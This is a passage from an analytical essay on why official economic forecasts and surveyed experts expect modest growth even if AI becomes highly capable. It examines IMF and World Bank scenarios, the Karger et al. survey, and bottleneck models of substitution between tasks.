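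Some of these economists allow for progress in AI. Acemoglu says the exposure ratings he used reflect anticipated improvements, including new software built on language models. In the Penn Wharton model, savings grow for decades. The World Bank describes Goldman Sachs's estimate as assuming that AI will continue to improve. But the progress they allow for is much less than AI would need to outperform people at most cognitive work. Acemoglu's 27 percent figure, for example, is an average from experiments published in 2023, and it does not change as AI improves.

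The omission of innovation matters more. If AI only makes existing work cheaper, it stops raising growth once firms have adopted it. If it also speeds up invention, it can raise growth for as long as that effect lasts. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek included both effects in 2023. They assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that these workers produce about 60 percent of the economy's value, which gives a gain of 18 percent over ten years. They then added one percentage point a year for faster innovation. Their total of 2.8 points a year is much higher than the institutions' estimates, but still not explosive. Because the extra point was an assumption, this shows only that an estimate can include innovation without reaching explosive growth.

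A number calculated this way is weak evidence about how near transformative AI is. The 2023 experiments would probably have found savings of about 27 percent whether or not much more capable systems were going to exist in 2030. They might have found somewhat larger savings if AI were on a faster path, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 but not exactly 1.

### Whether leaving something out is a judgement

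The economists who make these estimates have been open about their limits. Acemoglu says what he leaves out, and the Penn Wharton researchers advise "considerable caution" and explain that their model doesn't account for new products or better quality. A reader who treats their figures as predictions of everything AI might do is misusing them. But these limits also weaken the estimates as evidence against transformative AI. The Penn Wharton figure of 0.15 points can't show that new products will be unimportant, because the model leaves them out.

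A second reply is that the ten-year horizon is deliberate. Governments and businesses need to know what AI will do over a period they can plan for, and past technologies took far longer than ten years to have their full effect. The IMF researchers who studied Europe used five years because they thought the framework could not capture longer-term, transformational effects. This is a good answer to someone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2050, but a weaker one to someone who expects it by 2031, which falls within most of the periods these estimates cover.

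The most serious reply is that economists often leave out what they consider unlikely, so an omission need not mean they overlooked something. Acemoglu's paper is the best example. He mentions experts who believe that AI able to perform essentially all human tasks "could be around the corner", and in a footnote he cites Korinek and Suh's results and other writers' expectations of explosive growth. He also recognises that AI could have revolutionary effects by changing how science works, but says he leaves this out because large-scale advances of that kind "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame".

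Acemoglu had therefore considered the possibility and rejected it, at least for the following decade. His opinion is real evidence for the informed-disbelief reading, since he is among the most prominent economists to have studied automation. But the evidence is his judgement about science, which takes up one sentence in a long paper. The 0.66 percent estimate adds almost nothing to it, because he had excluded the possibility before he began to calculate. He made this judgement in 2024, so it doesn't take account of anything AI has done since.

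Researchers who borrow his framework don't necessarily share his reason for leaving science out. The IMF team says it chose a five-year horizon because of what the framework can measure, which is consistent with thinking that transformational effects are likely in the 2030s. An omission that began as one economist's judgement can become a standard part of a method, and later users may never have considered whether to include science.

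### What the IMF's baseline assumes about AI

The institutions' baseline forecasts combine recent trends and current data with staff judgement and a list of assumptions. Estimates such as Acemoglu's may influence that judgement, but staff are not required to add up the effects of AI task by task.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, lists several of its assumptions at the front. It assumes that exchange rates, after adjusting for inflation, will stay at the average level they had between 31 July and 28 August, apart from a few European currencies that it holds fixed against the euro. It also assumes that governments will maintain their established policies, and that oil will cost $95.74 a barrel in 2026 and $87.39 in 2027. Holding exchange rates constant lets IMF economists forecast growth without also forecasting currency markets, though they surely don't believe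 that rates will stand still. Such assumptions are useful in ordinary years, but they would make little sense in an economy about to start doubling in size every three years, since exchange rates and government policies would hardly stay the same.

*IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) also reports the IMF's assumption that the boom in AI demand will moderate. The assumption concerns spending on data centres, chips and similar equipment. It could be a considered view that the boom has gone too far, or a cautious default like the one for exchange rates.

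It is harder to tell whether the baseline includes any productivity gains from AI. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) attributes the IMF's US growth forecast to consumption, fiscal policy and technology investment. It does not list productivity as a reason, which fits Georgieva's view that the productivity gain will come later.

*AI investment cushions global economy against war shocks, says IMF* (Asoodani, 2026) reports that the IMF's July update credited both AI investment and productivity gains with supporting the economy. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) listed a reassessment of expectations about AI-driven productivity among the main risks to growth. Such a reassessment would be a risk only if those expectations were already supporting the economy, most likely through share prices and investment. Companies build data centres because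 they hope for large productivity gains in the 2030s, so those hopes can raise growth in 2026.

The most plausible interpretation is that the baseline contains a lot of AI spending and at most a small productivity gain.

### The scenarios beside the baselines

Institutions can discuss unlikely outcomes in alternative scenarios without changing their baseline. If their economists took explosive growth seriously but thought it improbable, we might expect those scenarios to include it.

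The October outlook's section on the risks around its baseline includes three scenarios about AI. 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), a Chinese article based on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes them. In the optimistic scenario, businesses adopt AI widely, productivity improves, and the economy has a "Goldilocks" period of strong growth and controlled inflation. In another, AI fulfils its promise, but chipmakers and other suppliers can't keep up with demand. Inflation and interest rates rise, and growth weakens for a while before the productivity gains arrive. In the worst scenario, AI or the profits from it fall short of expectations and investors lose confidence. American investment falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge, and world growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower.

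The IMF stressed that these scenarios were not forecasts and did not indicate which was most likely, but they still show which possibilities its staff thought worth modelling. The pessimistic scenario is a financial crash, the kind of event the IMF exists to prevent and deal with. AI spending is large enough to make that a reasonable concern. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. The optimistic scenario, a Goldilocks economy, resembles a very good period of ordinary growth that central bankers would recognise from the past.

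Georgieva's comments that week suggest that this reflects more than the IMF's responsibilities. According to 凤凰网, she said that people tend to overestimate a new technology's short-run effects and underestimate its long-run effects, and that current expectations were too high. This is skepticism about the next few years from the IMF's own head, and it fits her estimate of half a point a year. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, said that AI could be the most far-reaching change to the American and world economies of his lifetime, but the Federal Reserve's longer-run growth projection was 2.0 percent. The two are consistent if he expects the change to be slow, or if the projection, which is a median of officials' views, doesn't reflect his own.

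The World Bank published numbers for its scenarios in June 2026. It starts from world TFP growth of 0.8 percent a year in the 2020s and 2030s. One scenario adds 0.6 percentage points, the midpoint of existing estimates, and another adds 1 point, in line with more optimistic estimates. In the third, which the Bank calls transformative, TFP grows by about 2.7 percent a year. That rate comes from the strongest ten years of productivity growth on record in any economy. World growth in the 2030s would then be the fastest since the 1970s.

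The Bank describes these scenarios as illustrative upper bounds, partly because they apply the same gains to rich and poor countries. But the way it chose them rules out anything unprecedented, because the first two repeat other economists' estimates and the third repeats the best decade on record. This procedure would have produced the same maximum of 2.7 percent even if transformative AI were four years away. The Bank also uses "transformative" in a much weaker sense than usual.

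Limiting scenarios in this way is reasonable because economists can study how a country grew at 2.7 percent and judge what it would take for others to do the same, whereas a scenario with 30 percent growth would require guesses about nearly everything. The Bank's economists also judge from history that AI's wider effects are likely to unfold gradually. Even so, we can infer little from the scenarios about how likely they think it is that growth will exceed anything on record.

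### Where the IMF discusses explosive growth

IMF economists have considered the possibility of transformative AI. In December 2025, the IMF held a two-day workshop with the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, which Korinek leads at the University of Virginia. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion and reports that parts of the technology industry now regard an estimate of eight to ten years for artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, as conservative.

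On the second day, about fifty people, including IMF staff and outside experts on AI and economics, worked through two scenarios over a five-year horizon. Both assumed that AI would be able to perform a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s, so participants could focus on how quickly businesses would use such AI rather than whether it was possible. In the slower scenario, regulation, public resistance, and shortages of skills and infrastructure hold adoption back. In the faster one, which the note calls runaway diffusion, automation spreads through the whole economy, many people lose their jobs, and a few large AI firms gain a great deal of economic power.

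The participants expected productivity and output to rise in both cases, and by more in the runaway scenario. They thought companies would invest more but households that had lost their income would spend less, so the effect on prices was unclear. They also expected governments that rely on taxing wages to lose revenue just as more people needed support. These discussions covered much more than half a point of extra growth, and they show that IMF staff have thought about what would happen if highly capable AI arrived soon.

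Barhoumi and colleagues also explicitly discuss explosive growth, writing that if AI automates AI research, the result could be bounded or explosive, depending on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next and how quickly returns diminish. They give more space to the reasons for doubt. Energy supplies, work that needs a person to be present, and slow organisational change could all keep growth modest even if AI became extremely productive at the tasks it took over. Using a model that separates computer work from physical work, they say that explosive growth is unlikely without a major structural change.

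This is better evidence for informed disbelief than any baseline, because the economists heard the case for rapid change from people who take it seriously and still put more weight on the obstacles. But the evidence is limited. The note records a range of views from a workshop and carries the standard disclaimer that these are not necessarily the views of the IMF. It discusses what growth would depend on, and most of the scenario exercise assumed the technology would arrive. The doubts it records are therefore mainly about how the economy would respond, and they give little reason to think that highly capable AI is far away.

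The note also makes it less likely that the institutions omit explosive growth because no one there has thought about it. Some IMF staff have examined the case, but it is hard to tell from the baseline whether any of them found it convincing. Barhoumi and colleagues write that policymakers can't assume any single "baseline" AI future, yet the IMF has to publish a single baseline for growth.

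## What experts forecast when told to assume rapid AI progress

A baseline growth forecast combines an opinion about how fast AI will improve with an opinion about what better AI would do to growth, and readers can't separate the two from the final number alone. Karger and colleagues asked respondents how likely rapid AI progress was, and then asked for a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of growth assuming that progress happens. If economists expect modest growth even when they assume very capable AI, their doubts about explosive growth, like those from the IMF workshop, are mainly about how the economy would respond to AI.

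### How the survey worked

The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest at think tanks and similar organisations. Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour.

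Respondents read three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle nearly all such jobs that take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, research that used to take years takes months or days, and AI systems can run companies as well as highly competent chief executives. Robots in this scenario also do housework faster and more reliably than most people.

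A capability counted only if AI was about as reliable as a human professional and cost no more. Respondents also read that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or slow integration might keep businesses from using it. The rapid scenario therefore describes highly capable AI and very good robots, and respondents had to judge the economic effects themselves.

Each respondent gave a probability for each scenario, an overall growth forecast, and a growth forecast for each scenario. They also gave 10th and 90th percentiles for the overall and rapid-scenario growth forecasts.

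### Growth in the rapid scenario

All four groups thought the rapid scenario was the least likely of the three. The public gave it the highest probability, and the AI experts gave it only slightly more than the economists did. The growth figures in the table are medians, in percent per year.

| Group | Average chance of rapid progress | Overall, 2025–2029 | If rapid, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | If rapid, 2045–2049 |
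|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 18% | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

No group's median forecast is close to 10 percent growth a year, let alone 30. Output would double in 20 years at the economists' median of 3.5 percent, and in a little over 13 at the AI experts' 5.3 percent. The AI experts disagree a lot, though. A quarter of them forecast growth of 10 percent or more in 2045–2049 if progress is rapid, while three quarters of the economists forecast 4.5 percent or less.

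The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the earlier growth forecast covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030. Most of that growth would come before AI reached the level in the rapid scenario, so the 3.3 percent forecast is mainly about growth in the years leading up to highly capable AI. The later forecast is better evidence of what economists think such AI would do to growth, because it starts fourteen years after the scenario's date, which gives businesses time to adopt the technology.

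But nobody forecast growth for 2030 to 2044. An economist who expected growth to be very fast in the 2030s and then return to normal could have given modest answers for both periods. Some economists described a milder version of this. One expected rapid progress to raise growth by 2030 much as computers and the internet did in the 1990s, with the boom fading by 2050. Another thought that most of AI's effect on the level of output would already have happened by then.

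### The tails and the reasons

The economists were less certain about growth in the rapid scenario than about growth overall. Their typical 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for annual growth in 2045–2049 were 1 and 7 percent, compared with 2.3 and 9.3 percent for the AI experts. Karger and colleagues also pooled each group's answers into a single distribution. If progress is rapid, growth in 2045–2049 has about a 5 percent chance of exceeding 10 percent a year under the economists' pooled distribution, and about a 10 percent chance under the AI experts'.

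These chances depend partly on how the researchers filled in the tails, which they did by fitting a normal distribution, or bell curve, to each person's three percentiles. Very high values are extremely rare in such a curve, and three percentiles reveal little about a small chance of 30 percent growth. The survey is good evidence that most economists consider explosive growth unlikely even with highly capable AI, but it can't be used to tell a 5 percent chance from one close to zero.

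Economists' most common explanation was that businesses take a long time to adopt a new technology and reorganise around it. The median economist expected slow adoption even if progress is rapid, with generative AI assisting with only 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. Someone who imagines AI systems working alone around the clock would find these figures low for a technology that can outperform nearly everyone.

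According to Karger and colleagues' summary of the written answers, some of the economists doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Others thought that rapid progress might reduce output by driving people out of the workforce or causing unrest or war. The median economist expected the share of adults who are working or looking for work to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050 if progress is rapid, which would be a very large social change.

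A few respondents considered much more extreme outcomes. One economist entered growth of minus 100 percent as the 10th percentile for 2050, to represent at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and 20 percent growth for the best case, a "material utopia for all". Respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh an ageing population and political trouble. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure in such a world.

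### What a headline forecast reveals about its author's view of AI

A forecaster's overall expectation should be the average of her conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability she gives each scenario. For 2025–2029, the economists' median forecasts were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 in the moderate one and 3.3 in the rapid one. Their average probabilities were 38.6, 47.4 and 14.0 percent. The weighted average is

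0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

which matches their overall median of 2.5 percent.

Now suppose the economists had given rapid progress a 50 percent chance, and had reduced the other two probabilities in proportion, to about 22 and 28 percent:

0.224 × 2.0 + 0.276 × 2.6 + 0.500 × 3.3 ≈ 2.8

Experts would forecast 3.3 percent growth if they were certain of rapid AI progress and 2.3 percent if they thought it impossible, so each extra ten percentage points of probability adds about a tenth of a point to the growth forecast. If they raised their probability by 33 percentage points, their view of AI would be completely different, but their growth forecast would rise by only about a third of a point. The White House's baseline is at least 0.7 points above the other institutions' baselines, and no one would conclude from that gap that its economists expect highly capable AI by 2030.

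The result depends on how much growth the forecaster expects under rapid progress. The table shows the result for forecasters who expect 10 or 30 percent growth in the rapid scenario but agree with the economists about the other two scenarios.

| Chance of rapid progress | Expected growth if rapid means 3.3% | If rapid means 10% | If rapid means 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
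| 14% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 6.2% | 16.2% |
| 100% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 30.0% |

An economist's mean growth forecast of 2.5 percent is strong evidence that she doesn't expect rapid AI progress only if she believes such progress would bring very fast growth. Few of the economists surveyed believed this. If the institutions' economists think like those surveyed, they would publish an ordinary forecast whether or not they expected highly capable AI by 2030, and the forecast's likelihood ratio for the claim that such AI is near would be very close to 1.

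This arithmetic is exact for means but approximate for medians. For the AI experts' 2045–2049 forecasts, weighting the scenario medians by the average probabilities gives 3.7 percent, but their overall median was 3.0 percent. One reason for the difference is that the median answers to different questions can come from different people.

The individual answers fit the calculation fairly well. Economists who put the probability of rapid progress above 10 percent, the median for economists, had a median overall growth forecast of 2.6 percent for 2025–2029, compared with 2.2 percent for the rest. The two groups' answers overlapped heavily. When they assumed rapid progress, those who thought it more likely forecast slightly less growth, 3.3 percent compared with 3.5 percent.

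In February 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, answered a shorter version of the main survey's questions. LEAP's economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, and its AI experts gave it 23 percent, compared with 15. Yet the economists' median overall growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5 percent in both surveys. Assuming rapid progress, LEAP's economists expected growth of 3.0 percent in those years and 4.0 percent in 2045–2049, compared with 3.3 and 3.5 percent in the main survey.

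Karger and colleagues suggest that LEAP's higher probabilities may reflect shortening AI timelines, since most of the main survey took place before LEAP's. The two panels also had different members, which may explain part of the difference. Doubling the probability of rapid progress still left the headline forecast unchanged.

LEAP also included 51 computer scientists, a group the main survey lacked. Their median forecast for 2025–2029 was 5.0 percent if progress is rapid, and a quarter of them forecast at least 9.3 percent. They may have been less worried than the economists about delay, or less aware of its causes.

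LEAP has continued to ask about AI progress and its effects separately in later surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) covers a new round of questions about when rapid progress will arrive. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, also from the institute, reports that forecasters in another round associated rapid progress with a doubling of GDP growth in advanced economies. If growth would otherwise be about 2 percent, doubling it would give about 4 percent, roughly what Karger and colleagues report for their experts as a whole.

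### Whether experts disagree about AI or about economics

Cunningham compared fourteen published estimates of AI's effect on growth and wrote in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." If he is right, an economist who forecasts a modest effect probably doubts that highly capable AI is coming, and her forecast is some evidence against it. Karger and colleagues conclude instead that forecasters disagree mainly about economics. In that case, she may well expect highly capable AI but doubt that it would raise growth much.

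They tested this by dividing up the variance of the growth forecasts, which measures how widely possible outcomes spread around their average. They first fitted one distribution to each economist's overall forecast and another to her forecast for the rapid scenario. They used these and her probability of rapid progress to work out her implied forecast for slow or moderate progress, treating those two scenarios as one. They then pooled everyone's distributions and split the total variance for 2025–2029 into four parts.

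| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about whether progress will be rapid | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individual forecasters' own uncertainty, which doesn't explain why they disagree. Nearly all of the disagreement is about growth within a scenario. That disagreement accounts for 16.1 percent of the total variance, and other disagreement accounts for 0.3 percent. The AI experts' figures are similar, at 14.3 and 0.5 percent.

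This looks decisive, but the 0.3 percent is not a direct measure of how much economists disagree about AI. In the researchers' method, that part of the variance equals

(average growth if rapid − average growth otherwise)² × variance of the probabilities given to rapid progress

The published figures imply that the economists' average growth forecast was about one percentage point higher under rapid AI progress. With a gap that small, even strong disagreement about AI can hardly affect growth forecasts. If half of the economists had been certain of rapid progress and the other half certain it would not happen, then with the same one-point gap, disagreement about AI would have contributed about 0.24 to the variance in their forecasts. Disagreement about growth within scenarios contributes about 0.36, so the method would still have attributed most of the disagreement to economics.

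The same differences of opinion about AI would matter far more if economists generally expected rapid progress to raise growth by much more. With everything else unchanged, disagreement about AI would become the larger source of variance once the gap exceeded about seven percentage points. In an example that Karger and colleagues invented to explain their method, two forecasters expect growth of 8 and 6 percent if progress is rapid, and about 2 percent otherwise. They put the probability of rapid progress at 40 and 10 percent, respectively. Disagreement about AI accounts for 11 percent of the variance in this example, and disagreement about growth for only 3 percent.

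Cunningham and Karger et al. may therefore both be right, but about different people. People who think highly capable AI would bring explosive growth disagree mostly about whether and when that AI will arrive. Most of the economists in the survey don't think it would bring explosive growth. Cunningham's comparison also included models in which AI automates nearly all work, and few survey respondents had expectations that strong. But his explanation doesn't fit the typical economist in the survey, whose growth forecast stayed modest even when she could assume that the AI would exist.

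Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the 16.1 percent may include some disagreement about AI. Each scenario combines research, software, creative work and robotics, so two people who assume rapid progress may picture AI with different abilities. They may also differ on how far it exceeds the minimum for rapid progress. The researchers think this had a limited effect because the written answers were fairly consistent. Respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. But an economist who assumes weaker robots than the rapid scenario describes may forecast lower growth for that reason, and the calculation would treat this as a disagreement about economics.

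Treating the slow and moderate scenarios as one also hides some disagreement about AI. The middle half of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17 and 60 percent. This disagreement probably explains only a small part of the 16.1 percent, since the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were 0.6 percentage points apart.

### How far to trust the answers

Respondents saw a chart of past growth while they entered their forecasts. Karger and colleagues accept that this may have kept the answers too close to historical rates. If it did, respondents partly followed the habit that the convention reading attributes to institutions, of starting from the past average and adjusting it slightly. The chart's influence can't have been overwhelming, because the AI experts saw it too, and a quarter of them still forecast growth of at least 10 percent in the late 2040s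 if AI progress is rapid.

The economists' probabilities may also have been anchored. The question about the scenarios included results from an earlier expert panel, which on average had expected 30 percent of experts to choose the slow scenario in 2030, 48 percent the moderate one and 22 percent the rapid one. The economists gave the moderate scenario an average probability of 47 percent, but they gave the rapid one less than 22 percent, so they did not simply copy the panel's figures.

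The researchers offered ten $500 prizes to the experts who best explained their forecasts, but none for accuracy. No one will be able to score the 2045–2049 forecasts for more than twenty years. Rewarding good explanations encourages careful thought, but it may also favour a well-documented argument from history over a bold guess about something unprecedented.

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147, or about 3 percent, completed the survey. Removing people who did not meet the criteria left 121. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two of the 69 came from the list of well-known economists. The researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents to correct for this, which lowered the economists' forecast for 2045–2049 under rapid progress from 4.0 to 3.5 percent.

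Weighting by experience and region can't correct for differences in how interested people are in AI. People willing to spend eight hours on questions about AI probably take it more seriously than most of their colleagues, so the typical economist may be more sceptical than the respondents were. The respondents were also mainly academics, and the people who prepare official baselines may think differently.

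These problems make the exact medians unreliable, and a better survey might have found 5 percent where this one found 3.5. They are less likely to explain the whole gap between 3.5 and 30 percent. Four groups with different training and stakes in AI gave medians well below 10 percent, and so did LEAP's separately recruited members. The survey therefore supports the informed-disbelief reading on whether highly capable AI would cause explosive growth. It supports that reading much less on whether such AI is coming, because the economists thought moderate or rapid progress by 2030 was more likely than not.

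The Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polls more of the prominent economists whom the survey largely missed. It asked its American and European panels whether AI would lead to a "substantial increase" in the growth of real income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. In *AI and Growth*, 46 percent of the American panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed, with answers weighted by each economist's confidence. On the European panel, 44 percent agreed, 50 percent were uncertain and 6 percent disagreed.

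Very few of these economists were confident that AI would make little difference. But the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* defines a substantial effect as one that makes "a difference that matters for the behavior involved", with no numerical threshold. Anything from an extra half point of growth a year to an extra twenty points could qualify. The question also doesn't specify how capable AI will become, so an economist who answered "uncertain" may have been unsure about the technology, the economy's response to it, or both.

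## The economic case that very capable AI would not bring explosive growth

The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed typically expected growth of only 3 or 4 percent a year, even when asked to assume very rapid AI progress. If they have good reasons, the informed-disbelief reading rests on more than professional habit. Many of them pointed to slow adoption. Economists also make the more formal argument that an economy needs many kinds of work at once, and AI may improve some far more than others.

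### How bottlenecks limit growth

Suppose AI made architects' drawings free and instant. A builder would save the architect's fee, but she couldn't put up many more houses with the same bricklayers. Bricklaying would be the bottleneck, a part of production that AI does not improve and that therefore limits total output.

Economists express this with a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces from its inputs. Let total output Y depend on the amounts y1, y2 and so on of many different tasks:

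Y = (y1^((e−1)/e) + y2^((e−1)/e) + …)^(e/(e−1))

Here e is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. As e approaches 0, tasks have to be combined in fixed proportions, and extra drawings are useless without extra bricklaying. When e is below 1, the exponent (e−1)/e is negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks towards zero as the supply of that task grows without limit. The other tasks' terms remain, which keeps total output finite. If e is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task makes total output unlimited.

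Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use this function to calculate what an economy gains when some of its tasks become free. Let s be those tasks' present share of all costs. In a competitive market, a task's share of costs equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. When the tasks become free and unlimited, their terms vanish and the sum falls to 1 − s of its old value. Raising that to the power e/(e−1) gives

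new output / old output = (1 − s)^(−e/(1−e))

If half of the economy's work becomes free, output doubles when e is 0.5 but rises by only 19 percent when e is 0.2. Spread over ten years, the doubling adds about 7 percent growth a year, and the 19 percent gain adds about 1.7 percent. The table gives the extra yearly growth, in percent, for other values.

| Share of costs that becomes free | e = 0.2 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.75 |
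|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.0 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 12.9 |
| One half | 1.7 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 23.1 |
| Nine tenths | 5.9 | 10.4 | 25.9 | 99.5 |

The case for modest growth therefore depends on both tasks being poor substitutes for one another and a large share of the economy's work staying expensive. If AI and robots made nine tenths of all work free within ten years, annual growth would reach double digits at any elasticity of substitution of 0.3 or more.

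There is fairly good evidence that the elasticity is below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour that mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because those estimates include the flexibility that firms gain by automating tasks. They also point out that information technology's share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power has become vastly cheaper and more plentiful. If tasks were good substitutes, businesses would have shifted so much of their activity towards computing that its share would have grown.

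It is much harder to say how far below 1 the elasticity is. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic's research arm for economic and social questions, the Anthropic Institute, uses 0.5 and notes that estimates range from below 1 to above it. These estimates all come from periods when machines took over particular tasks and people kept the rest, so they may be a poor guide to a technology that could take over most of what people do.

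### Jones's 19 percent

Charles Jones has made the best-known recent argument that bottlenecks, which he calls weak links, would limit growth from AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

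The economics blog Conversable Economist reports one of Jones's calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, or 50 percent of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives the same result when s is one half and e is 0.2. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, also gives 0.2 as the elasticity in Jones's work with Tonetti.

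Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft uses different inputs. It treats cognitive work as a third of GDP and sets the elasticity e to 0.3, which also gives a gain of about 19 percent, though the draft reports 18. *The Compounding Fail*, a blog post about an earlier summary of Jones's paper, mentions a gain of roughly 50 percent over a decade from automating cognitive labour. The formula gives exactly 50 percent if cognitive work is a third of GDP and e is 0.5. Free cognitive labour could therefore raise GDP by 19 percent or 50 percent, depending on the value of e, which economists can't measure well. Even a 50 percent gain over a decade would add only about 4 percent a year.

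The formula also makes the pessimistic assumption that the amount of every remaining task stays fixed, so none of the people who used to do the free tasks move to the others. If all the workers and equipment from the free half of the economy instead moved to the other half and were just as productive there, the amount of each remaining task would double, and total output would be twice what the formula gives. With e at 0.2, the economy would end up 2.4 times its original size instead of 1.19 times, and the extra growth over ten years would be about 9 percent a year instead of 1.7.

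In practice, an accountant won't become an equally good electrician, and retraining takes years. Much of the remaining work also needs land, machines or materials that displaced office workers don't bring with them. The true gain would therefore lie between these two figures. Jones's 19 percent is close to the bottom of the range for an economy in which half of all work has become free, and a forecaster who relies on it has to explain what the displaced workers will be doing.

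### How quickly the bottlenecks disappear

A calculation with a fixed share of free tasks can't show how growth changes as AI takes over more tasks. To study that change, Jones and Tonetti first looked at past automation. They estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs. Automating a task helps mainly because productivity at that task then grows at the machines' faster rate. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, the country would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023.

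They then simulated the future with a model in which automation also speeds up research, and research leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the whole business sector, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model stops making sense at that point.

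Jones presented a later version in May 2026, in which growth in the faster simulation passes 10 percent within about fifteen years and reaches 13 percent. He concluded that growth could explode, "but slowly". Although Jones is the leading advocate of the bottleneck argument, his disagreement with people who expect explosive growth is largely about timing.

Neither simulation is a reliable guide to the next ten years. In the faster one, growth starts at 4.2 percent, about twice what the United States has had. The slower one depends on how much work machines have taken over since 1950. Jones and Tonetti estimated this by querying ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". If automation proceeded half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

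The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts the model but not its account of which tasks will remain. Jones's examples of work that people will probably do for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and caring overnight for a confused patient with dementia. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labour by about 2030. After that, people would no longer be the weak links, and growth would depend on things like energy. He forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. His argument is sound if the robots arrive on time, but he infers their arrival mostly from AI's progress at cognitive tasks, which does not guarantee similar progress at physical work such as wiring.

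### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas make the fullest recent case against explosive growth in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already under way. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and Moll has bet money against growth of 15 percent. They call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this is not a forecast.

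They advise readers to think about levels of income before growth rates. Someone who asks how much richer people will be in fifteen years may answer "twice as rich" and feel that this is a lot, but it implies growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent would make people ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. If growth starts slowly, at 2 percent for the first five years, it has to average about 6 percent over the next ten for income to double in fifteen.

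This is useful advice, because 15 percent growth sounds like a moderate compromise between 2 and 30 until we work out what it means. But the advice isn't independent evidence. Our sense of how rich people could be in fifteen years comes from living in an economy that grows at 2 percent, so any break with the past will seem implausible to us, even one that is about to happen.

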